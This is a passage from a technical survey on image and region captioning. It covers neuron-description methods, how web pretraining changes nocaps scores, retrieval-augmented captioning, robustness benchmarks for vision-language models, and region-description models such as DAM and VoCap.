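score(w) = average over the crops of the highest similarity between the crop and a retrieved caption containing w

A crop counts as zero if none of its five captions contains the word. If "shaggy" appears in captions with similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 for two crops and doesn't appear for a third, the word's score is 0.19, well above FALCON's threshold of 0.08.

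FALCON then looks for similar images that hardly activate the neuron, and discards words that also describe those images. For one neuron that responds to a shaggy breed of dog, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". MILAN's correction instead lowers the score of phrases that are common across neurons.

Kalibhat and colleagues asked people to choose the best explanation for each of 115 neurons. They chose FALCON's 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and NetDissect's 0.1%. But the question favoured FALCON, because people had to pick the words that fitted the strongly activating images and not the weakly activating ones, and only FALCON had used the weakly activating images to choose its words.

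The method also needs neurons with enough strongly activating images. A later thesis, *Interpreting Visual Representations and Mitigating their Failures* (Kalibhat, 2024), reports that individual neurons explain less than 20% of what the networks represent. Groups of neurons explained more, because images that activate two neurons at once tend to be more alike.

### The closest comparison with COCO captions

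An appendix to the FALCON paper comes closest to testing a COCO-trained captioning model on this task. Kalibhat and colleagues replaced the retrieved captions with captions from BLIP-2, in a version labelled "caption COCO". People compared the two versions' explanations for 91 neurons, and preferred the version with CLIP and LAION 58.1% of the time and the version with BLIP-2 41.8%.

BLIP-2 had already been trained on a very large collection of web images and text, according to the paper, so this doesn't test a model that learned from COCO alone. The label suggests additional training on COCO captions, but the text calls the captioning "zero-shot", which usually means no training for the particular task. The two systems differ in method as well as data, since one retrieves existing captions and the other writes new ones.

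Still, 41.8% is better than one might expect if COCO-style captions were useless for regions, and FALCON's word filter may help explain why. In the earlier test on Visual Genome crops, extra training on COCO halved BLIP-2's CIDEr but didn't reduce its noun overlap with human descriptions. FALCON keeps individual words and discards the sentence, so a caption that reads like a description of a whole scene does little harm if it names the right object. The filter can also remove scene words, such as "field", if they fit the weakly activating images too.

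### Testing the description on the neuron

People can judge whether a description fits a set of regions, but the regions may misrepresent the neuron, because the 15 strongest activations show only the extreme end of its behaviour. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) therefore tested descriptions on the neurons themselves.

Kopf and colleagues' method uses an image generator to make 50 pictures from a description, then measures the neuron's activation on these pictures and on ordinary photographs. The main score is the AUROC, here the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does. To check the method, they used neurons in the output layers of four classifiers, where each neuron stands for a known class. The correct class names scored 0.98 to 0.99, and random names scored 0.44 to 0.49.

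They then tested 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose from a list of words, and INVERT chooses from the labels of a dataset.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
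| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's descriptions were often little better than random ones. In a separate test on several layers of ResNet18, both MILAN and FALCON scored about 0.5.

The test disadvantages descriptions that don't name an object. MILAN produced phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily turn into useful pictures. For the ImageNet networks, the standard prompt also asked for "a close up of" whatever the description named, which suits an object such as a coffee mug better than a kind of edge. The other two methods also had some advantages. INVERT chooses its labels by AUROC, the same measure the test uses, and CLIP-Dissect's word list included the labels of the dataset each network was trained on.

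FALCON's low score should also be read with caution. With its original settings, it would have described fewer than 50 of ResNet18's neurons, so Kopf and colleagues removed its thresholds to test it on randomly chosen neurons. But FALCON still did worse than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT in an additional comparison on the 27 neurons that met the original settings.

The low scores weaken the case that region captions are enough. A phrase can resemble what people wrote about the regions and still be too vague to predict what activates the neuron. The scores don't mean that COCO would have been a better source of descriptions, because CoSy didn't test a COCO-trained model.

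### Describing only what the mask leaves visible

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, described neurons in the macaque visual cortex without collecting any new captions. They studied 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area, and 205 in V4, a later one. For each neuron, they used a digital twin, a network trained on the monkeys' recorded responses to predict how the neuron would respond to other images. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twin and selected the 15 predicted to activate the neuron most and the 15 predicted to activate it least.

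The researchers used Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, to caption each image. They covered everything outside a circle with a black border and instructed the model to "completely ignore the mask and only describe what is visible inside the circle". They also asked for exact colours, textures and positions, without speculation. A model trained only on COCO's captions can't take such instructions.

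The border also makes the task easier in one respect, because it hides everything outside the circle from the model. MILAN's mask highlights a region, but the encoder still processes the whole photograph, so a caption for the crowd can describe athletes instead. Lad and colleagues didn't compare prompts or count the captions that mentioned something hidden, so the effect of the instruction itself is unknown.

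Gemini then summarised what the 15 captions for each extreme had in common. The team worked from captions because vision-language models are poor at comparing many images at once, especially when the common feature is a contour or an orientation. The team also prompted Gemini to use concrete visual terms in the summary, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye". The caption that called felt a tennis ball lacked this kind of detail.

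To test a summary, an image generator made new pictures from it, and the team rotated, resized and shifted them to get the strongest predicted effect. Random photographs went through the same adjustments. These are the percentages of neurons for which the best picture reached the most extreme 5% of predicted responses to natural images:

| Area and target | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
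|---|---|---|
| V4, strong activation | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, weak activation | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, strong activation | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, weak activation | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The rows for weak activation leave out neurons that are almost silent anyway. The lower result in V1 may come from features such as precise orientation, which are hard to describe and hard for an image generator to draw.

All the responses in the test came from the digital twins, not living monkeys. ImageNet also provided the screening photographs, and every model in the process has probably been trained on similar images, so the results may be worse for other kinds of image. Even so, the descriptions contained a lot of information about what activates these neurons, and a general model wrote them from a detailed prompt, without a new set of human region captions.

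## Does broader training data remove the failure?

Broader training data mostly removes the failure for photographs of objects that COCO lacks. CIDEr scores on the out-of-domain part of nocaps have risen from about 30 for the first COCO-only model to more than 120 for models trained on millions of web images before COCO. There is less evidence of improvement for cartoons and other images that look nothing like ordinary photographs. Models also don't learn from more web data which region somebody wants described, because each web text accompanies a whole image.

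### The same captions after different pretraining

Pretraining is a first round of training on a large, general dataset, and fine-tuning is a shorter second round on data for a particular task. If COCO's captions alone caused the failure, a model fine-tuned on them should fail no matter how broad its pretraining was.

The best test of this comes from *Scaling Up Vision-Language Pre-training for Image Captioning* (2021), which introduced a captioning model called LEMON. The team trained one version on COCO's captions alone. Other versions of the same size first learned from web images and their alt-text, and then from the same COCO captions. The team left COCO and Visual Genome out of the web data. These are the CIDEr scores on the nocaps validation set:

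| Image-text pairs before COCO | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 81.4 | 62.6 |
| 3 million | 96.0 | 91.7 | 88.1 |
| 12 million | 104.5 | 100.7 | 96.7 |
| 200 million | 107.7 | 106.2 | 107.9 |

Web pretraining raised LEMON's out-of-domain score by 45 points and its in-domain score by 16. The model's design, final training data and objective stayed the same. In both pretraining and final training, LEMON learns to fill in hidden words of a caption, which is a variant of maximum likelihood training. So COCO's captions and the objective are not enough to cause the low out-of-domain score unless the model also lacks training on other images and words.

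The captions changed in the same way. The COCO-only version captioned a killer whale "a picture of a cat with a red tail", while the pretrained version captioned it "a black and white image of a killer whale". The COCO-only version also captioned a dinosaur skull "a close up of a tree branch". Its caption for a tuba, "a large metal instrument", was true but vague, while the pretrained version named the tuba.

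The COCO-only version of LEMON already relied on some broad visual training. Its features and labels come from an object detector that, according to *BLIP* (2022), learned from 2.5 million images with human-drawn boxes. This probably helps explain why this version of LEMON has an out-of-domain score twice the 31.3 of UpDown, the original nocaps baseline, on the same photographs. Training on web pairs then adds images and words together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning what a tuba looks like from the effect of learning the word "tuba".

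The amount of web data mattered more than its source. Training on 12 million image-text pairs from the team's own collection gave results within 0.3 CIDEr points of training on an existing dataset of that size. Larger models also benefited more from large collections. The largest LEMON model, trained on 200 million pairs, scored 120.2 CIDEr on out-of-domain images.

### What the leaderboard scores measure

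Other well-known nocaps results come from *VinVL* (2021), *SimVLM* (2021), *BLIP* and *BLIP-2* (2023). All the models below trained on COCO captions before the test. Some papers call such results "zero-shot", by which they mean only that the model didn't train on nocaps.

| Model | Image-text data before COCO fine-tuning | Out-of-domain CIDEr, validation |
|---|---|---|
| VinVL, original result | None | 87.4 |
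| VinVL, pretrained and re-run by the LEMON team | 5.65 million images | 88.3 |
| LEMON, large | 200 million pairs | 111.3 |
| SimVLM, huge | 1.8 billion pairs | 115.2 |
| BLIP, large encoder | 129 million images | 115.3 |
| BLIP-2, OPT 6.7B | 129 million images | 124.4 |

The two VinVL scores measure different things. The original model learned captioning from COCO alone, with help from a strong detector, a second stage of training to optimize CIDEr, and constrained beam search, which forces detected objects into the caption. It scored only 66.1 on the hidden test set. The 88.3 is from a model with caption pretraining. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives 83.1 for a pretrained VinVL of the same size, so a difference of a few points between two papers may mean little.

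SimVLM's largest version scored 102.3 on the out-of-domain part of nocaps without fine-tuning, 111.0 after fine-tuning on 1% of COCO's training data, and 115.2 after fine-tuning on all of it. Fine-tuning on COCO therefore improved the score even on objects that COCO's captions rarely or never mention. Some of this gain must come from learning COCO's wording, since the nocaps workers wrote their captions in nearly the same interface as COCO's. It is puzzling, however, that the same model without fine-tuning scored only 32.2 on COCO but 101.2 on the in-domain part of nocaps, because a difference in wording should have lowered both scores.

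BLIP used COCO's captions even more widely. The team fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained model on COCO, one to generate captions and one to check whether a text matches an image. The first generated a new caption for every web image, and the second discarded any text, new or original, that didn't match its image. For one image, the original text was "from bridge near my house", and the new caption described birds flying over a lake at sunset. The team then pretrained a fresh model on the cleaned collection.

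Going from 14 to 129 million images without cleaning raised the overall nocaps score from 102.2 to 105.4. Cleaning the 129 million images with large versions of the two models raised it to 109.6. On out-of-domain photographs, cleaning with the large versions gave a score of 111.5, against 105.7 with smaller ones. With 14 million images, generating the new captions by random sampling gave an overall score of 105.1, against 103.5 for beam search, even though the checker rejected more of the sampled captions. The team suspects that beam search produces safe, common captions that teach the new model little. COCO-style captions can evidently help with unfamiliar objects if they describe a wide range of images.

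BLIP-2 can do well on unfamiliar images with much less caption data. *Bootstrapping Vision-Language Learning with Decoupled Language Pre-training* (2023) compares versions pretrained on 4 million and 129 million images and reports out-of-domain scores of 112.5 and 123.4, respectively. But the 4 million figure leaves out the other large collections already used to train the model's image encoder and language model.

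### What the higher scores hide

BLIP-2 scores almost the same on in-domain and out-of-domain photographs (123.7 and 124.4), but people score higher on the out-of-domain ones (95.7, compared with 84.4 in-domain). BLIP-2's lead over people therefore shrinks from 47% in-domain to 30% out-of-domain. The COCO-only LEMON goes from 8% above people to 35% below them. BLIP-2 thus avoids most of the drop relative to people, but not all of it.

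A higher CIDEr score can also come with more invented objects. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* applies CHAIR, which measures how often captions name absent objects, to out-of-domain nocaps photographs. The pretrained VinVL named an absent object in 21.2% of captions, compared with 10.0% on COCO, though this comparison is rough because the object lists differ. The effect of training on CIDEr is easier to interpret because the photographs stay the same. This training raised the out-of-domain CIDEr score from 83.1 to 87.5, but it also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 21.2% to 32.1%. On COCO, that share rose only from 10.0% to 10.9%, so tests on COCO alone would have missed most of this increase.

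### Could the models have seen the test photographs?

The nocaps photographs come from a public collection, so a web-scale training set may contain some of them or near copies. BLIP-2's pretraining data include 115 million images from the LAION web collection. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, lists such data contamination among the problems of benchmark design.

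Contaminated training data could include a benchmark's reference captions or only its photographs. The reference captions for the nocaps test set are not public, so a model is unlikely to have learned them. On that set, the largest LEMON model scored 110.1 on out-of-domain images, against 91.6 for people. The original VinVL, which was trained without web captions, scored 21 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, so LEMON's 10-point drop isn't good evidence that it had memorised the validation captions.

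Copies of the test photographs are harder to rule out. If a web page shows one with the text "dolphins beside our boat", a model trained on that page may learn the right word from the test image. Its score would then overstate how well it recognises dolphins in new photographs.

Two of LEMON's results suggest that copies aren't the main cause of the improvement. The first 3 million pairs produced more than half of the out-of-domain gain, and a sample that small probably contains few of the 4,500 validation photographs. Copies should also be about equally common among in-domain and out-of-domain photographs, yet the out-of-domain gain was almost three times as large. The second result is weaker evidence because the in-domain score had less room to rise. Searching the training data for near copies of the validation photographs and scoring those photographs separately would give a firmer answer,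 as would testing on photographs taken after the training data were collected.

Nocaps has become a different test for models trained on broader data, even if that data contains no copies of nocaps images. Tubas are rare in COCO's captions, but they are no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on many captioned tubas. A high score therefore shows that broad data made the object familiar, and gives little evidence about how the model would caption an image that is still unlike anything in its training data.

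### Looking up captions of similar images

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to keep COCO as the captioning data and look up extra text for each new image. SmallCap uses CLIP to find the four stored captions that best match the image. It places them in the decoder's prompt between "Similar images show" and "This image shows", and the decoder completes the final sentence. Training adjusts only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model.

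Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning*, tested how much SmallCap's performance depends on its stored captions. With captions from COCO, it scored 68.3 on out-of-domain nocaps validation photographs. Adding captions from the web raised the in-domain score from 87.4 to 94.2 and the out-of-domain score to 91.2. The out-of-domain score is close to that of the LEMON version pretrained on 3 million pairs, though the designs differ. Like the detector labels in constrained beam search, the retrieved captions supply words that COCO lacks, but the decoder doesn't have to use them. The system still depends on broad visual training, because CLIP has to recognise the image well enough to find suitable captions.

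Retrieval can also introduce new mistakes. For a photograph of a truck in front of a building, three of the four retrieved captions contained the word "elephant", two of them because they described signs to Elephant and Castle, an area of London. SmallCap wrote "an elephant is parked in front of a building". Without retrieval, it correctly mentioned a truck.

To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues gave the model captions retrieved for other, randomly chosen images. On COCO validation photographs, its CIDEr score fell from 120.1 to 70.1, well below its score without retrieval. In another test, the model received one relevant caption and two irrelevant ones. In 20.8% of cases, it copied words that the two irrelevant captions shared.

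The training data encourage this copying. With four retrieved captions, words that appeared in most of them also appeared in the human captions for 99.2% of the training examples. Copying such words was almost always right, so training did little to teach the model to check them against the image, much as a model might learn to mention a mouse beside every keyboard.

The team's remedy is to train with less reliable retrieved captions, drawing four at random from the best seven matches instead of always using the best four. One variant always keeps the best match and picks the other three at random. It raised the out-of-domain score from 68.3 to 71.5 with COCO captions and from 91.2 to 93.3 with web captions. But when all four captions were irrelevant, the COCO score improved only from 70.1 to 72.6. The remedy makes the model a little better at handling imperfect matches but doesn't teach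 it to reject four bad ones.

### Training on several kinds of image

Another approach is to train on several existing caption datasets in the hope that the model will generalize to a new one. In *Crossing the Gap* (2023), Ren, Mao and colleagues used COCO, Flickr30k, VizWiz, and one set each of bird and flower photographs. They trained models on four of these datasets and tested them on the fifth.

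Their method, LSML, adds a term to maximum likelihood training that brings the features of similar images closer together. It judges similarity partly from the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the captions:

overlap = number of visual words shared / number of different visual words in either caption

Take "A brown bird is sitting on a tree branch" and "A black and white bird with red eyes sitting on a tree branch". They share "bird", "sitting", "tree" and "branch" out of nine different visual words, so the overlap is 0.44. That is above the threshold of 0.20, and the two images count as similar. For an image a, a similar image p and a dissimilar image n, training then reduces

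max(0, d(a, p)² − d(a, n)² + δ)

where d is the distance between two images' features and δ is a margin. The term reaches zero once the dissimilar image is farther away than the similar one by a large enough margin. The method also compares whole sentences, so that "car" and "vehicle" can count as similar.

These are the CIDEr scores on the dataset left out of training:

| Left-out dataset | M² Transformer | LSML |
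|---|---|---|
| COCO | 41.8 | 53.2 |
| Flickr30k | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| VizWiz | 18.4 | 21.3 |
| Flowers | 11.1 | 14.4 |
| Birds | 7.8 | 9.6 |

LSML improved scores on every dataset, but they are still low compared with the score of about 131 that an M² Transformer gets on COCO after training on it. Simply mixing datasets may not help much either. In the 2021 survey of captioning methods, an M² Transformer trained only on COCO scored 47.4 on Flickr30k, higher than the 40.0 it scored in this experiment after training on COCO and three other datasets. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may differ in other ways.

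The choice of datasets seems to matter more than their number. With COCO left out, LSML scored 24.1 after training on VizWiz and birds, and 44.7 after training on Flickr30k and birds. Flickr30k's photographs are more like COCO's. The measured distance from COCO's image features is 0.009 for Flickr30k and 0.025 for VizWiz, where 0 means no difference. Adding flowers to a mix of Flickr30k, VizWiz and birds raised the score by only 1.3 points.

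Some of the mistakes on birds are surprising because the training data for that test included COCO, and "bird" is one of COCO's 80 classes. A missing word can't explain why an earlier method, EISNet, captioned a small yellow bird as "a white and black cat is standing on the sidewalk". LSML's caption was "a small yellow bird is sitting on a rock", which Ren and colleagues present as a success. That caption would still get a low CIDEr score, because the human captions for that dataset list details such as belly colour and bill shape.

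### How newer models answer questions about difficult images

The results so far in this section are all for free-form captions. Two benchmarks from 2026 test vision-language models on harder images, but both score the models' answers to questions.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this image contain a [class]?" The images come from COCO, LVIS (another collection of everyday scenes) and two sets of street photographs for self-driving research. None of these sources includes medical scans or satellite images.

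The benchmark uses "out-of-distribution" in an unusual sense, to cover objects that are easy to overlook or have little to do with the main scene, and familiar objects in odd forms. To find them, the team used CLIP and BLIP-2 to score how well each object's name matched the image. They flagged an object if its score was very low or if another name scored higher, and people then checked a sample. In theory, a perfectly trained scorer of this kind measures pointwise mutual information, so a low score means the image gives the scorer little usable evidence for the object.

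These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Ordinary objects | Flagged by one scorer | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

The models often missed objects that were in the image. LLaVA-NeXT answered yes to only 41.5% of the hardest questions whose correct answer was yes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest questions from 63.5% to 73.5%, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects from 92.0% to 78.1%.

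Part of the drop follows from the design, because the test uses objects that two similar models, CLIP and BLIP-2, did poorly on. Choosing the objects with other scorers changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most 2.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on using those two. The tested models are also old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Lin and colleagues also checked for contamination by estimating how many image-text pairs of this difficult kind appeared in models' training data, and 49 of 50 models met the 5% limit they set. But this check counts only matching pairs, and the photographs may well have been in the training data with captions about something else. COCO's captions seldom mention a doorknob in the corner of a kitchen, so a model could have been trained on a photograph of the kitchen many times without learning to report the doorknob.

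Results on damaged images are more encouraging. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. They altered the images in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparisons use nine of the models.

On MMBench, whose questions mostly require looking at the image, these nine models were 85–91% accurate with clean images. Most mild changes to the images lowered their accuracy by a percentage point or less. Noise and compression usually did little harm, whereas some COCO-only models had written captions barely better than random words after heavy JPEG compression. The two studies used different levels of distortion and different measures, so they don't show how much of this improvement comes from broader data.

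Changes to an image's spatial structure lowered scores more, even when they looked mild. A strong reduction in brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a weak blur like that of frosted glass lowered them by 8.1 and turning images upside down lowered them by 10.3. The largest drop, up to 34 points for some models, came from a strong setting called "upsample", a form of resampling. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disturb the small patches the encoder divides an image into. If so, this may be related to the drop in caption scores when a CLIP captioner received the same crops at a larger size.

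Some questions hardly need the image. To measure this, the team calculated

visual gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

The average was 46.7 points on MMBench but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, university-style questions. On average, Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with altered images than with clean ones. High accuracy on altered images can therefore mean that the model barely used them. Contamination could have the opposite effect, because if a model has memorised some of the clean images, altering them would make it look more fragile than it is.

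Neither benchmark measures how often these models write irrelevant captions. A question names the object and limits the possible answers, but to write a caption, the model must choose what to mention. A model might correctly answer that an image contains a dolphin and still write a caption about a surfer. In the earlier experiment with covered objects, classifiers using the models' internal features were more accurate than the models' answers, so a model's output can fail to reflect information in its features.

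A wrong answer doesn't imply a bad caption either. A model that misses a traffic sign half hidden behind a tree gets an OODBench question wrong, but "a bus on a busy city street" may still be a good caption for the photograph. That caption would be irrelevant only if someone had asked the model to describe the sign.

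## What do models trained to describe regions do differently?

A model trained on descriptions of parts of photographs can learn to describe a traffic sign without mentioning the bus next to it. COCO's captions don't teach this. Training on regions clearly makes captions of everyday regions more relevant. It is much less certain that this training helps with objects and kinds of image missing from the region data, because most tests use ordinary photographs.

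### Sentences tied to boxes

All 108,249 photographs in Visual Genome are also in COCO, but people wrote new descriptions for them. Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Genome*, asked a worker to draw three boxes on a photograph and describe what each contained. The next worker saw similar earlier descriptions and had to write new ones. This continued until the photograph had 50 descriptions. To keep phrases like "sky is blue" from becoming too common, software rejected any description that was too close to an earlier one for the same photograph or to one of the 100 most common in the dataset.

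The descriptions average five words, and most of the boxes are 10–15% as wide as the photograph. Only one or two descriptions per photograph summarise the whole scene.

Krishna and colleagues then trained the same captioning model, NeuralTalk, on two kinds of text and tested it on crops of Visual Genome's boxes. Crowd workers judged 43.03% of the captions correct when the model had learned from region descriptions. When it had learned from captions of whole Flickr photographs, they judged only 1.6% correct. (The text names the Flickr dataset as Flickr30k and the results table as Flickr8k.)

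Few experiments count bad captions on crops this directly, but the gap has several causes. The region-trained model learned from millions of descriptions, many times more than either Flickr dataset offers, and its training photographs came from the same source as the test crops. Even with these advantages, its captions were incorrect more than half the time. An incorrect caption can still be relevant, for example if it only gets a colour wrong.

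A retrieval test by Johnson and colleagues suggests that the region-trained model's higher score in the DenseCap experiment reflects more than familiarity with Visual Genome's phrasing. They gave each model four region descriptions from one photograph and had it find that photograph among 1,000 by computing how probable the descriptions were for regions of each candidate. The language prior for a phrase like "red light" is the same for every photograph, so it mostly cancels out of the ranking.

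The median rank of the right photograph was 9 for the COCO-trained model and 7 for the region-trained one. The region-trained model also located the described region at least roughly for 10.8% of descriptions, compared with 5.3% for the COCO-trained model. Region training therefore seems to have improved how well the model matches words to parts of images, as well as its style, although some of the gain may come from adaptation to the look of cropped images.

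The advantage of region training was less reliable in dense captioning, which means finding regions and describing each one. The full DenseCap model starts from a grid of candidate boxes, adjusts their positions, keeps the 300 most promising and writes a phrase for each. A prediction counts as correct if its box overlaps a true box enough and its phrase is close enough to the human one. With the true boxes supplied, region training raised average precision from 14.11 to 21.90. With boxes proposed by a network, the COCO-trained captioner scored 4.27 and the region-trained one 4.26. With boxes from an older method, the COCO-trained captioner was ahead. Johnson and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

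### A full view and a close view

Visual Genome's phrases are too short to teach a model to describe a region in detail. *Describe Anything* introduced DAM, a model designed to do this. DAM receives the full image and a masked crop around the region. The crop is at least 48 pixels wide and high, so even a tiny region comes with some surroundings.

The mask enters separately from the pixels. For the full image I and its mask M, the encoder starts from

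x = E_I(I) + E_M(M) + P

where E_I and E_M turn each patch of the image and of the mask into a vector, and P records the patch's position. The image itself stays unchanged. A drawn outline, by contrast, can blend into the background, cover part of the object or make the picture unlike the model's training images.

A second encoder processes the crop in the same way, but it also draws on the full image's features, z. After each layer it computes

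h′ = h + tanh(γ) × CrossAttn(h, z)

The crop's features are h, and CrossAttn is cross-attention, which attends to z with weights that depend on the crop. The number γ starts at zero, so at first the full image adds nothing and the pretrained model works as before. If training raises γ to 0.5, 46% of the context signal is added. The language model receives only the combined features, so the second view doesn't lengthen its input.

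General vision-language models wrote the first descriptions used to train DAM. People had already made the region outlines and class names for other datasets, including LVIS and COCO-Stuff, which both label COCO's photographs. For each region, a general model received a crop, a masked image and the class name, and expanded the name into a detailed description. Because it was given the name, it did not have to identify an object with little context, which is the hardest step for such a model. DAM then learned to write the same descriptions without the name.

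In a second stage, a detector and a segmentation model found objects in 593,000 unlabelled images, and a version of DAM described the objects. Filters kept only examples with high confidence scores, including one for how well the image and text matched. The two stages produced descriptions of about 1.46 million regions.

### Scoring a description without a reference

A detailed description often contains true details that a human reference leaves out, so DLC-Bench tests descriptions with questions instead of comparing them with a reference. A language model reads each description, without the image, and answers multiple-choice questions about the region. The benchmark has 892 questions about 100 regions in everyday photographs.

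Positive questions check for details the description should include, such as the location of a stove's control panel. The description gains a point for the right location, loses one for a wrong location and gets nothing if it leaves the panel out. Negative questions check for details the description should leave out, because the object lacks them or because they belong to something else in the photograph. The description gains a point for omitting such a detail and loses one for mentioning it. If the description misidentifies the object, it can't earn points for either kind of question, which stops a random caption from scoring well just by leaving details out.

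Suppose a region has four positive questions and four negative ones. A description that gets two details right, gets one wrong and omits one scores (2 − 1)/4 = 25% on the positive questions. If it avoids three unwanted details and mentions the fourth, it scores (3 − 1)/4 = 50% on the negative questions. The average of the two scores is 37.5%.

This scoring can catch the frisbee sentence when the requested region is the lawn. Unlike CIDEr, it can also score a wrong caption below a refusal. However, the benchmark is small, and a false detail doesn't lower the score if no question covers it.

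These are the scores in per cent for some of the models in *Describe Anything*:

| Model | Positive questions | Negative questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 79.6 | 61.5 |
| o1 | 46.3 | 78.8 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5 | 75.2 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20.3 | 62.2 | 41.2 |
| VP-SPHINX 13B, full image | 11.7 | 33.2 | 22.5 |
| VP-SPHINX 13B, crop | 26.3 | 71.6 | 49.0 |
| DAM 3B | 52.3 | 82.2 | 67.3 |

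The first four are general models, which received a crop and a masked image. They are old by late-2026 standards. VP-SPHINX was an earlier region captioner, and several others like it scored below 30%. The team's explanation is that many of these region captioners learned from short phrases, so they add background details, guess or make things up when a prompt asks for more.

How a general model receives the region matters even more than which model is used. Switching to marks drawn on the image lowered GPT-4o's score from 61.5% to 17.1% and o1's from 62.5% to 14.4%.

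### Data, context and detail

Adding the full image to DAM's enlarged crop raised the average score by only 1.9 points. The positive score rose from 47.3% to 52.3%, but the negative score fell from 83.6% to 82.2%. Context seems to help the model identify details, though it may also lead to slightly more unwanted content.

The benefit of using two views depends on how the model combines them. Joining the features of the full image and a tight crop end to end reduced accuracy to 42.4%, below either view alone, while combining them through cross-attention gave 63.2%.

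The team also roughly separated the effect of the training data from that of the design. After further training on the team's region descriptions, VP-SPHINX's average rose from 22.5% with full images to 50.2%. DAM's design reached 63.8% with descriptions from the same segmentation datasets. The new data added about 28 points to an existing region captioner, and changing the model added another 14. The two models also started from different pretrained systems, so the two-view design doesn't account for all 14 points.

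More varied data also helped. DAM scored 53.3% when trained on LVIS alone, 63.8% with the other labelled datasets added and 67.3% with the unlabelled images as well. VILA-1.5, the general model DAM starts from, scored 33.0%. Even with LVIS alone, which consists of COCO photographs, the new design and detailed descriptions of regions added 20 points.

### When a mark is not enough

Other teams that used general models to write region descriptions ran into the same difficulty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DenseWorld-1M* that both general models and specialised region captioners struggled to identify a marked object in a complex scene, even though the region captioners had already been trained on regions. The scene's main objects, or similar objects nearby, often influenced the description. The paper gives no error rate.

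Their remedy has three steps:

1. A large vision-language model, InternVL-2.5 78B, receives only a crop of the object and writes a brief description of what it is and how it looks.
2. The same model receives the full image with the object marked, along with the brief description, and writes a detailed one that includes the surroundings.
3. A different model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, checks the result and discards inconsistent descriptions.

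Suppose the object is a folded umbrella beside a man on a bench. From the marked photograph alone, the model might describe the man. The crop leaves out the man's face and the rest of the bench, so the first step is more likely to produce "a folded black umbrella". The second step can then add where the umbrella is while keeping the description about the umbrella. If the crop is misleading, though, the mistake in the brief description carries over into the second step, and only the check can stop it. Li and colleagues don't report how often each step fails.

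The resulting dataset has one million images and 23.1 million object descriptions, averaging 111 words each. To label images faster, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter region captioner. It receives a crop of each object and adds a learned code for the object to the full image's features at the positions covered by the object's mask. On RefCOCOg, a set of phrases that identify objects in COCO photographs, it scored 116.6 CIDEr, while the earlier region captioner Osprey scored 108.3. Both models were trained on Osprey's data, so this result supports the new design but doesn't measure the value of the new descriptions.

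In *VoCap*, Uijlings, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found much the same with video. When they drew a red outline around an object and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe it, the model sometimes described something in the background instead. Blurring everything outside the outline helped. They also told the model it could reply that it couldn't do the task if it was very uncertain.

The team checked descriptions of 50 objects by hand, and 88.0% named the right kind of object. Some mistakes were close, such as "sock" for a shoe. In others, the outline surrounded a piece of clothing but the description was of the person wearing it. Uijlings and colleagues call this an "actor bias", a tendency to describe a nearby person or animal instead.

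VoCap, a smaller model trained partly on these imperfect descriptions, did better than the process that produced them. It scored 47.8 CIDEr against human descriptions of objects in video, compared with 40.5 for Gemini with the same outline and blur. BLIP-2, given crops of the object with the background removed, scored 21.9, though it saw only single frames and couldn't describe movement. For a phone in somebody's hand, Gemini wrote "A hand is holding something", while VoCap described a small, dark, rectangular phone. The VoCap paper suggests that training on many examples smooths out some of the errors. That works only if the errors vary, because the new model would learn any mistake that the labelling model makes consistently.

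### Captions that lead back to the region

A newer kind of training rewards a caption if a model can use it to find the region again. *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026) describes the procedure. The model writes several candidate captions for a region R. For each caption, it then makes several attempts to locate the described region, and the reward depends on how well the results agree with R. For masks, one natural measure of agreement is

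agreement = area in both masks / area in either mask

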